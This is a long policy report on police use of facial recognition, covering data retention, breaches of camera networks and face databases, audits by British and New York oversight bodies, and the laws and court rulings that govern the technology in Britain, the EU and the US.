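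It is harder to decide whether to delete the picture of someone the system wrongly flags. That person is not on the watchlist, so there is a strong privacy argument for deleting it. But the picture is also the best evidence of the error, and deleting it immediately could protect the police from a complaint.

A reasonable compromise is for the police force to block operational staff from accessing the person's picture, store it for a fixed period that gives the person time to complain, and keep it longer only if they do. The force could keep the score, settings and decision without the picture. The National Physical Laboratory removed face images before its analysis because it did not need them to measure performance.

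Keeping a record of every alert would affect few people, so it is far less intrusive than keeping a searchable record of everyone who passes the cameras. In London in 2026, the cameras sent one alert for about every 1,600 faces scanned, and nearly all the alerts were correct.

### Breaches of cameras and face databases

The most serious documented misuse of a city camera network by criminals took place in Mexico City in 2018. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes how a hacker working for a drug cartel watched people entering and leaving the US embassy, picked out an FBI official, and used the official's phone number to get call records and location data. According to the FBI, he also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The cartel used the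 information to intimidate potential sources and witnesses, and killed some of them.

The audit does not explain how the hacker got into the camera system. He might have exploited a technical flaw, stolen a password or paid an employee, so we can't tell from this case which defence would have worked. The audit also does not mention facial recognition. The cameras were dangerous even without it, because the hacker could use them together with phone data.

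Good security can keep many intruders out of a surveillance system, but no defence is perfect, and anyone who breaks into a network that covers a whole city gains the same reach as the police. In *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and concludes that whoever builds a surveillance system can't control who will use it, which is too strong as a general rule.

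Physical theft is another risk, because cameras hang in public places. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy after hackers breach*, reports that hackers extracted 1.6 million images from one stolen number plate camera made by the US company Flock Safety. Although an outside expert said the hackers had not breached the company's cloud network, the camera alone held a large record of people's journeys.

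Central accounts can expose many cameras at once. In March 2021, hackers gained administrator access at Verkada, a US company that runs cameras for its customers over the internet. They could reach about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals, schools and jails.

Face databases can leak through contractors. A subcontractor on a US border pilot copied travellers' photographs to its own network without the border agency's permission or knowledge, so the agency's defences did not protect the copies. In 2019, attackers broke into that network. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later reported that the breach had compromised about 184,000 face images, and that at least 19 had appeared on the dark web.

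Some misuse involves no break-in. *Flock's nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny* (Kimery, 2026) describes misuse cases alongside security disclosures about Flock's cameras. In Moscow, the seller who gave Anna Kuznetsova a month of records of her own movements may have had a contact with a valid password.

### Defences

Storing less data is the most reliable defence. Thieves can't take images that a camera has already deleted, and a hacker who breaks into a live system that stores no templates can't search last month's movements. Encryption protects the images left on a stolen device, provided the thieves can't also extract the key.

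To limit damage from a stolen password, a force can require a second proof of identity, give each employee access only to the cameras they need, and separate the camera network from other systems. Suppliers' maintenance accounts need the same limits. Contracts should also forbid suppliers from copying images, and the force should check that they comply.

These measures do not stop an employee with legitimate access from misusing the system. Requiring a case number for each search deters casual misuse, but an employee can invent one. Someone outside the team should therefore compare a random sample of searches with real cases. The software can also flag unusual behaviour, such as an officer searching for the same woman every evening. Employees must not be able to edit the search log, or they could erase evidence of their own misuse.

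Face data needs special protection because people cannot replace their face as they would a stolen password. A thief who obtains templates and the neural network that made them could search for the same people in other pictures. The watchlist also needs protection against tampering. An intruder who adds a photograph could make the police look for an innocent person, and one who deletes an entry could let a fugitive pass undetected.

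MS-ISAC, a US group that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity, responded to the inspector general's audit with *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025). The paper recommends rigorous cybersecurity standards for police and policies for mobile devices and radios. The mobile device policies matter because the Mexico City hacker used an official's phone as well as the cameras.

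People may also try to deceive the recognition software, to avoid a match or to pass as someone else. ISO/IEC 19795-1 excludes such attempts, so a low miss rate in a standard accuracy test does not show that the system can withstand them. ISO/IEC 9868 includes a clause on security evaluation and the detection of such attacks. Specialists should test the system's resistance to these attacks with the force's own cameras, and repeat the tests after software updates. The force can publish how often the attempts succeeded without publishing the methods.

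## Audits and inspections of police use

A police force can buy accurate software, secure it well and still arrest an innocent man because nobody checked where he was on the day of the crime. An accuracy test can't reveal this failure because it stops once the software produces a match. Auditors examine what happens next by reading case files and search logs, interviewing staff, and comparing their actions with the law and the force's own rules.

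### What an auditor can learn from records

Accuracy tests do not detect custody photographs that police should have deleted. If the software matches one of these photographs to the right man, the match still counts as correct. An auditor can find the failure by checking the outcome of the man's case against the deletion rules.

Records also show whom officers choose to check. In South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected for checks with the force's facial recognition app in 2025, but about 7% of the population, according to freedom of information figures reported by Bot Mutiny. They were about four times as likely as other people to be checked. The reason isn't clear from the figures. Officers may have worked mostly in areas with larger minority populations, or been quicker to doubt the identity of people from minorities. An auditor could investigate by looking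 at where each check took place and what reason the officer recorded.

Auditors rarely have time to read every file. A random sample of 400 searches is enough to estimate how often a common failing occurs, to within about five percentage points, even if police made hundreds of thousands of searches. But it is a poor way to find rare harms. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, the 291,341 British searches in the year to March 2026 would have produced about 29 such arrests, but a sample of 400 would have only a 4% chance of including one. To find these cases, auditors should start with complaints and with people whom police arrested and then released, and work back to the search.

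### The police inspectorate's report

HMICFRS published its report on retrospective searches on 11 November 2026. The Home Office had asked for the inspection after tests found bias in the Police National Database's algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* of those tests said policing was "confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from that bias. The inspectors examined these practices in police forces and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime.

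Their findings undermine that confidence, because some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence, some made too few other enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Training should help investigators who don't know the rule, but it may do less for those who know it and are short of time.

Some of the unsuitable probe images contained several faces, so the software might search for a bystander instead of the suspect. CaraComp reports that inspectors also found police did not always log their use of the technology. Without a log, an auditor can't tell whether an officer skipped a check or did it without recording it.

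"Some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are not rates, so they can't be used to estimate how many searches went wrong. The finding that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match can't be used for this either, and far fewer searches may give the police something they can use. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of a positive match or lead in only 81 of 4,006 searches (2%), 57 from the Police National Database and 24 from a database of child abuse images. It also found that Police Scotland had no specific policy on retrospective searches, so reviewers had no force rule to check its staff against.

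Kathryn Stone, the inspector of constabulary who spoke for the report, called for a clearer legal framework, stronger national standards and better governance and oversight. Pete Fussey, who observed London's early live trials, pointed out that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny of AI systems. If so, a new law won't help much unless forces also train their staff and check their work. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the police remained committed to using the technology responsibly. He welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

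### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO's first audits of police use of facial recognition covered South Wales and Gwent. It published a summary in August 2025 and said it was "encouraged" by the results, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The ICO agreed the scope with the forces beforehand. It examined staff training, how long the forces kept personal information, and their data protection impact assessments. The ICO said its audits concentrate on governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology", as Police Professional's *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT* reports.

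The ICO's next two audits, of Essex and Leicestershire, covered different uses of facial recognition. Leicestershire was not using live facial recognition at the time, so the ICO examined its retrospective searches. Essex had already paused its live cameras after a test it had commissioned itself.

In August 2026 the ICO published an overview of its findings. Forces met the expected standards in some areas, but their compliance was "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. It called for clearer responsibility among senior officers, better training, and records of where personal information came from and who received it. It also told forces to take images for retrospective searches only from appropriate sources and not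 to keep them for too long.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. One likely reason is that a live deployment is a planned public operation with a named commander, whereas a detective can request a retrospective search from a desk. Retrospective searches therefore need more attention from auditors than they get from the public, especially since both known wrongful arrests in Britain began with one.

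The ICO's audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November 2026. It gave the force "reasonable" ratings, the second highest of four grades, but also made 29 recommendations and raised three urgent findings. Each grade sums up a whole area of work, so an area that is well run overall can still have a serious gap. Whether the force has fixed the three urgent problems is therefore a better guide to whether it can be trusted than the ratings are.

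### How the regulator missed the bias

When the ICO published its favourable summary on South Wales and Gwent, it did not know that the algorithm used for searches of the Police National Database was biased. It learned this just over three months later, despite what the ICO called its "regular engagement" with the Home Office and the police.

Some police forces knew enough about the bias to lobby against a stricter setting, but the Home Office and the police could choose what to mention in regular meetings. An audit limited to governance would not have made up for anything they left out, because auditors can confirm that a force has an equality assessment without testing whether its figures are right.

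The ICO would probably have uncovered the problem if it had made a standing request for the results of every accuracy test commissioned by the Home Office or a police force. It can legally demand information, but it has to know what to ask for. A duty to report test results without being asked would work even when the ICO doesn't know a test has taken place.

### New York's 26,000 searches

The inspector general for the New York City Police Department (NYPD), part of the city's Department of Investigation, audits the police's use of surveillance technology every year under a 2020 law known as the POST Act. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* reports that the office could not audit facial recognition searches in 2022 because different agencies submitted their requests in different ways and staff altered the original images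 before searching.

In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society, a group of public defence lawyers, asked the inspector general to investigate breaches of the NYPD's facial recognition rules. Its letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), also asked for the results to appear in the next annual audit. In April 2025 police had used facial recognition before arresting Trevis Williams, a 36-year-old father, over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. Williams is 6ft 2in tall and says the man they were looking for was 5ft 6in, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. If he is right, police checks failed to rule him out despite an eight-inch difference in height.

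The inspector general's findings became public in November 2026. The NYPD's Intelligence Division made about 26,000 searches in 2025, or 71 a day, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which draws on local press reports. About a third of them, or about 8,700 according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), went ahead without a supervisor's review.

Investigators had also searched with photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, which the department's policy forbids. If a detective thinks a blurred suspect looks like a certain actor and submits the actor's portrait, the software searches for people who resemble the actor. It may return a very high score, but the score measures resemblance to the actor, not the suspect, and more accurate software would not fix this. A second review would add protection here, because a supervisor who compared the probe image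 with the original footage could spot the substitution at once.

The inspector general made 17 recommendations. The NYPD's official policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), limits searches to a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, and under the department's rules a match is only a lead. The rules were therefore largely in place already, and the audit was useful mainly for showing how often staff ignored one of them.

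### Audits by universities

University researchers can ask whether police should use a system at all, or whether its rules are strict enough. Evani Radiya-Dixit's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from the University of Cambridge, scores police deployments using questions based on legal requirements and ethical guidance. She applied it to three uses of facial recognition by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. All three did not meet her minimum legal and ethical standards, and she supported a ban on police use of facial recognition in public spaces.

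Her audit covers older deployments, so it does not show whether current ones would pass. The result also depends on which standards the researcher treats as essential. However, the police can challenge a score against published criteria more easily than a general verdict, because they can dispute a particular answer or produce a missing document.

New York University's Policing Project audited the Seattle Police Department's Real Time Crime Center, where staff monitor camera footage. Barnett (2026) reports in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* that the project released its findings in November 2026 and recommended that investigators get a warrant before searching the footage. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed the existing rules could have given the centre a good report without considering whether it should require a warrant.

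### Independence, access and power

The auditors differ most in what they can see and what they can make the police do.

| Auditor | Position | Access | Power to order changes | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMICFRS | State inspectorate, independent of police forces | Inspects forces directly | None | Publishes progress on earlier recommendations |
| ICO | Independent regulator | Audits forces directly, but agreed the scope of its first audit with them | Can issue binding enforcement notices | Works with forces on its recommendations |
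| New York inspector general | City body outside the police department | Legal duty to audit every year, though it could not audit searches in 2022 | None; the police can reject recommendations | Publishes a yearly report on progress |
| University researchers | Outside government | Public documents and whatever the police agree to show | None | No formal duty |

University researchers are usually the most independent of the four but may see the least, since police can refuse them access. HMICFRS sees much more but cannot order a force to change. New York's inspector general (OIG-NYPD) also depends on persuasion. The office reported that the police had accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations it issued in 2024.

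Police can accept a recommendation without carrying it out. The New York City Department of Investigation's *OIG-NYPD Issues Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) tracks 275 recommendations, so residents can see which ones the police have left unfinished. The 107 recommendations in the ICO's overview also need a public list showing the progress of each. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a force has retrained its staff or only promised to.

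Regulators also need to follow up on binding orders. In May 2024 the ICO served the Metropolitan Police with an enforcement notice over its handling of freedom of information requests, and the force complied. But its performance wasn't good enough, and the ICO served another notice in March 2026, according to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police Service* (2026). Neither notice concerned facial recognition, but delays in answering these requests make it harder for journalists and researchers to examine how police use it.

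The Home Office has proposed a new independent watchdog, but existing bodies could do more in the meantime. HMICFRS already assesses all 43 forces in England and Wales through regular inspections. *HMICFRS updates and overview of publications* (Hancock, 2026) describes these inspections. If inspectors also checked a random sample of facial recognition searches at every force, they could measure how often officers made other enquiries before an arrest, and whether they did so more often by the next inspection.

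## Laws, court rulings and proposed regulators

Auditors can hold police only to existing rules, which differ widely. San Francisco's law forbids police to scan shoppers' faces to find a man wanted for theft. EU law also forbids this, because ordinary theft is not on its list of serious offences. However, police in Frankfurt can scan a street for a kidnapped child if a judge agrees. In London, a senior police officer can approve a search for thieves.

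Some laws ban certain uses. Others require approval before each use, set conditions that police must follow, or give people a remedy afterwards. Most combine several of these controls.

### Bans and their exceptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public. Remote identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually from a distance. Real time includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before they search the footage. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It has exceptions for three purposes:

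- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected or convicted of one of 16 kinds of serious offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

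Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law that allows it, and that law can be stricter than the Act. Hesse, the German state that includes Frankfurt, began live scanning around the city's main station in July 2025. Police use it to look for people including trafficking victims and those reported missing, and they need a judge's order.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it easier to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. Attending a march is not one of the 16 offences for which EU law allows real-time facial recognition, so using it to identify marchers would break that law. Civil liberties groups argued that Hungary's system was fast enough to count as real time. If police instead search the images days later, the EU ban on real-time use does not apply, although the marcher may receive the same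 fine.

The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. Clearview AI used pictures from the internet to build the database that led police to Angela Lipps.

Event detection falls outside the ban because it does not identify people, and most of it is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. That list does include software that infers emotions or intentions from people's faces or body movements, so a detector said to recognise suspicious intent from the way someone walks may face stricter rules than one that counts a crowd. Most of the limits on crowd counters and fire detectors have to come from data protection law and national rules such as the French Olympics law.

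San Francisco's 2019 ban forbids city departments, including the police, to use facial recognition. It is broader than the EU's ban because it covers searches of stored pictures as well as live scanning. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had nevertheless asked outside agencies to run searches at least five times, without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, obtained at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. Both figures are far below the 26,000 searches in New York in 2025, so the bans probably prevented many searches. But the figures include only requests that came to light, and a city ban is hard to enforce when police can ask a nearby force to run the search.

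### Approval before a search

Before police in the EU scan a crowd under one of the exceptions, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use. The police have to show objective evidence that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limit the people they look for, the area and the time. In an emergency they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. They must report every use to the data protection authority.

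The Act is much weaker on searches of stored footage. To look for a particular suspect or convicted person, police must ask a judge or an administrative authority for approval, beforehand or within 48 hours. The Act does not require that authority to be independent. Police need no approval to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. A detective who searches with a still of an unknown burglar, as in Alvi Choudhury's case, could rely on this exemption.

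These rules are among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which amendments agreed in 2026 postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay also affects a rule that two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police. Until the rules apply, searches of stored footage depend on national law and on an older EU directive that lets police process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

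Since July 2021, Washington State has required police to get a warrant before using facial recognition to identify people in real time or track them persistently, except in an emergency. A court order is enough if they are looking for a missing person. Unlike San Francisco's ban, the law allows police to search for a kidnapper, and the application leaves a record that someone outside the police can check later.

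How well a judge's approval protects people depends on the information in the application. In Fargo, a judge signed the warrant for Lipps without knowing that police had searched with a picture from a fake identity card. A judge can more easily refuse an excessive request, such as one to scan a whole city centre for a month, because its scale is obvious from the application.

### Who, where and why: the Bridges ruling

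English law has no specific statute on facial recognition and does not require police to get a judge's approval to use it. Police rely on their general powers, data protection and equality law, and their own published policies. The courts have therefore had to decide how precise those policies must be.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over the use of live facial recognition on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won most of his appeal in August 2020. Holgate and Farbey (2026), the judges in a later London case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, summarise the appeal court's reasoning.

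Under the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law". A published rule can leave some decisions to officers, but not so many that the officers determine its scope. South Wales Police failed this test because its policies let officers put people on a watchlist merely to gather intelligence about them, and gave no criteria for where to place the cameras.

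The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but this did not excuse the force. Police have therefore had a legal duty to look into bias since at least 2020. Despite this duty, the Police National Database's algorithm and Essex's software were tested late.

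Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The court thought the scanning had a negligible effect on a person whose data the system deleted immediately. That effect did not carry more weight because thousands of others were scanned too, since the court said that assessing proportionality required judgment rather than multiplication. Immediate deletion was crucial to the court's view of the technology, so a system that kept everyone's facial templates for months would raise a different question.

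### Shaun Thompson's stop and the 2026 ruling

On 23 February 2024, facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and asked for his fingerprints. When he refused, they threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* adds that they inspected him for scars and tattoos. He eventually proved who he was with a picture of his passport on his phone.

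The Metropolitan Police was using a threshold of 0.60 at the time and raised it to 0.64 that July. The higher threshold might not have prevented the alert, since close relatives can score well above 0.64.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court in May 2024. The force replaced its policy that September and paid Thompson a settlement. Big Brother Watch credits the legal action with the change, but the force had already decided in March to review its policy. Carlo and Thompson then challenged the new policy.

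It allows police to use live scanning in hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be (High Court, *Press Summary*, 2026). A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for how fast crime is rising. The offences that can put someone on a hotspot watchlist include theft, fraud, criminal damage and immigration offences.

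The claimants argued that police could still scan almost any crowded place. Their expert, Martin Utley, estimated that 47% of London could count as a hotspot. This is consistent with the definition, under which an area qualifies by reaching the top quarter of either ranking. If the two rankings were unrelated, 44% of areas would qualify. Adding the access routes around hotspots raised Utley's estimate to 85%, which fell to 62% when he later counted only roads and paths. The force replied that hotspots covered 25% of London, and that it could physically place cameras in only 7.6%.

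The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They found that the size of the area covered did not by itself determine whether the policy was lawful. The test was whether rules, rather than an officer's whim, decided where the cameras went. The policy set criteria for purpose, people and place, and required an authorising officer to refuse any use that was not proportionate. It also told officers that scanning was harder to justify the more people it affected, which is stricter than the appeal court's view in the Bridges case that the number of people affected made no difference.

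The policy only loosely links the people on a watchlist to the place where it is used. The force accepted that suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and some supervised offenders could go on any hotspot watchlist, wherever they lived. The claimants pointed to watchlists of exactly the same size in different places. Holgate and Farbey agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence, but said it concerned how police applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful.

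A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the case, analysed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The lists averaged 15,537 people, and each deployment found about nine of them (0.06%). The judges explicitly left open whether policing with such long lists was effective.

They also declined to consider permanent cameras such as those in Croydon, or whether the scanning was proportionate, which the claimants had not asked them to decide. They heard too little argument about racial discrimination for it to affect the result. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) examines the significant questions this narrow challenge left unanswered.

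The judges reviewed the Metropolitan Police's written policy, not how officers followed it in the street, and said the merits of the technology were not their concern. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, went further than the ruling by saying it confirmed that his force was using the technology "responsibly and with care".

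Thompson sought to appeal. Carlo said the appeal would try to reserve live scanning for the most serious cases, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*. An appeal on the same grounds could produce tighter rules about where scanning is allowed and how much discretion its operators have. It would be less suited to deciding whether scanning millions of people is proportionate, because the claimants left that argument out of their case.

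### Conditions in American law

American rules more often govern what police do after a match. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, limits searches to listed serious crimes and forbids police to arrest someone based on a match without other, independently obtained evidence.

Requiring other evidence besides a facial recognition match before an arrest addresses the failure behind most known wrongful arrests involving the technology. But if the rule doesn't define "other evidence", officers may be able to count a line-up based on the match. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams and Indiana's law rule this out.

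Virginia banned nearly all use of facial recognition by local police in 2021, but allowed it again from July 2022 if the software achieved at least 98% true positives in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. A test meant to protect innocent people also needs a limit on false positives. The Cognitec algorithm used in Britain, for example, exceeded 98% true positives at a setting where it still wrongly matched many Black women.

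New Orleans shows how easily police can ignore limits on facial recognition when nobody checks compliance. In 2022 the city replaced its ban with a law that allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes but not general live surveillance. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that police had been receiving live alerts since early 2023 from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests. The police superintendent paused them in April 2025. For two years, the reports required by the council had failed to reveal the practice.

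### Remedies after something goes wrong

A person can challenge a search only after learning about it. Washington State requires police to tell criminal defendants before trial that they used facial recognition. This does not help people whom police question and release, or who never learn that a camera flagged them. The EU instead requires police to report live use of facial recognition to regulators, who can look for patterns that one person would not see.

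A compensation settlement can also lead a police force to change its rules. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to review earlier cases in which facial recognition had led to an arrest warrant. Thompson's payment settled his own claim, and the court then considered only the new policy, so no judge ruled on whether his stop was lawful and there is no precedent from it for similar cases.

Fines work better against companies than against police. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, and taxpayers would ultimately pay those fines. An order to stop scanning or delete a database affects the police more directly than a fine.

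### Britain's November 2026 proposals

On 4 November 2026, the UK government responded to its consultation with plans for a single law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the law will cover other public bodies as well as police. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that it will apply to law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales. The consultation drew 1,849 responses, which the government does not treat as representative of the public.

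The Home Office describes four main changes for the police:

- A new independent watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing bodies. It will advise on standards and check whether forces comply.
- Suppliers' technology will need rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race before police use it.
- A statutory code of practice will set rules that every force must follow.
- In extreme cases, the watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction that stops a force from using the technology.

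The law would also require live scanning to be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that police use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. With nearly 18,000 people on a list, police can almost always believe that some of them could be nearby, so this requirement might barely tighten the London policy. But if officers needed a reason to expect each person, as British Transport Police does, they might have to remove most of the names from a London list.

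The bias test needs similar precision. The Corsight results showed that the same software can pass or fail at the same threshold depending on the length of the watchlist. A law that requires a test without specifying the watchlist, threshold and error rate would let a supplier pass under conditions that differ from police use on the street.

An injunction would be powerful, because a chief constable who disobeyed it could be in contempt of court. But the watchdog would first have to persuade a judge to grant one, and the government describes seeking an injunction as a last resort. Unless the watchdog could also issue binding notices for ordinary breaches, as the ICO can, it would have few options between making a recommendation and going to court.

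William Webster, who advises the government as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists seven questions:

- Which safeguards will be in the Act itself, and which only in the code?
- How will police measure necessity and proportionality?
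- Who will decide whether each technology works and is acceptable?
- What will meaningful oversight involve in practice?
- How will national technical and operational standards emerge?
- How will anyone enforce the separate code planned for businesses?
- Will the watchdog have enough resources?

Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends putting general rules, oversight and key safeguards in an Act, with detailed rules for specific technologies in secondary legislation. Ministers could then update a test standard without a new Act, but would need one to remove the watchdog. If the limits on watchlists appear only in a code of practice, a later government could widen them much more easily.

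The plans are to form part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster made his statement on 17 November. Police therefore still work under the existing rules while their use of facial recognition grows. The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, and 100 Metropolitan Police officers began testing the handheld version in November, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

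### Ban, license or regulate

#### A ban on live scanning

Supporters of a ban argue that live scanning treats everyone as a suspect, and that better software makes it more dangerous when a government wants to find its critics. They add that the cameras would still be in place if the rules changed after an election. They also argue that a ban is easier to check than a complicated policy, because any police van scanning faces would break it.

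The main argument against a ban is that it would leave some dangerous people at large. Many people would accept a few seconds of scanning to catch someone like the sex offender whom officers stopped in Denmark Hill. A ban on live scanning would have prevented Thompson's stop, but not the arrests of Choudhury, Lipps or Dillon, which all began with stored pictures. San Francisco's wider ban also covers searches using stored pictures, which deprives police of leads in cases where they have only a picture.

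#### Licences for serious crime

Under a stricter licensing system, a judge or independent body would approve each live search for named people suspected of serious crimes, or for people in danger. The AI Act follows this model, and Big Brother Watch also wants live scanning limited to the most serious cases. The European Court of Human Rights gave the approach some support in *Glukhin v. Russia*, where it said live use needs the strongest justification.

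Shorter watchlists would make false alerts much rarer. If police in London had searched for 500 people instead of about 17,800 between January and mid-October 2026, the expected number of false alerts would have fallen from 17 to about 0.5, assuming the shorter list had a similar mix of people. Shorter lists would also make scanning easier to justify to passers-by, because police would have to explain whom they wanted and why.

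Police would make fewer arrests than they do now, and would miss some that reveal serious offences by people on the watchlist for another reason. Applications would take time, though an emergency procedure like the EU's could limit the delay. A list of serious crimes offers little protection if the government can add to it. A state can also keep a contested use outside the licensing rules by running searches later instead of live, as Hungary's law shows.

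#### Wider use under a code

Rowley argues for wider use and warns Parliament not to "over‑regulate". His force reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, very few false alerts and the support of about 80% of Londoners. On this view, limiting scanning to the most serious crimes would protect people from a small risk of a brief stop but leave offenders free to harm others. A code can also improve ordinary practice that a ban on live scanning would not affect, such as how long police keep photographs and what they check before an arrest.

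It is unclear where wider use of facial recognition would stop. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use it over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. But The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that official documents already describe live scanning for administrative immigration enforcement, which need not involve a crime. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead to wrongful alerts.

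The table compares the likely effects of each approach if police obey it.

| Harm | Ban on live scanning | Licences for serious crime | Wider use under a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after false live alerts | Prevents them | Makes them much rarer | Reduces the rate, but more scanning can raise the total |
| Routine scanning of people not under suspicion | Prevents it | Reduces it | Leaves it, and probably increases it |
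| Wrongful arrests after stored searches | Leaves them | Leaves them, unless licences cover these searches | Reduces them if police must find independent evidence |
| Identifying protesters from stored footage | Leaves it | Leaves it, unless licences cover these searches | Depends on the code and on who can change it |
| Wanted people who stay free | Most | Fewer | Fewest |

People disagree about how much it matters to scan someone's face and immediately delete the data. The Court of Appeal held in the Bridges case that the effect of each scan is negligible, and that the total remains negligible however many people are scanned. On that view, wider use needs only modest benefits to justify it. Opponents of live scanning object to the whole network rather than to any single scan, because people who expect to be checked everywhere may stop going to protests, clinics or places of worship. The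 Equality and Human Rights Commission accepts that live scanning can help prevent crime but wants a stronger justification for it at protests, where it affects political freedom as well as privacy.

A ban and a code could also cover different technologies. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the new British law to cover any tool that identifies, classifies or monitors people for law enforcement, whichever public body uses it. A law limited to live facial recognition would not cover police officers' handheld apps, detectives' use of stored pictures, or council software that reports people for loitering.
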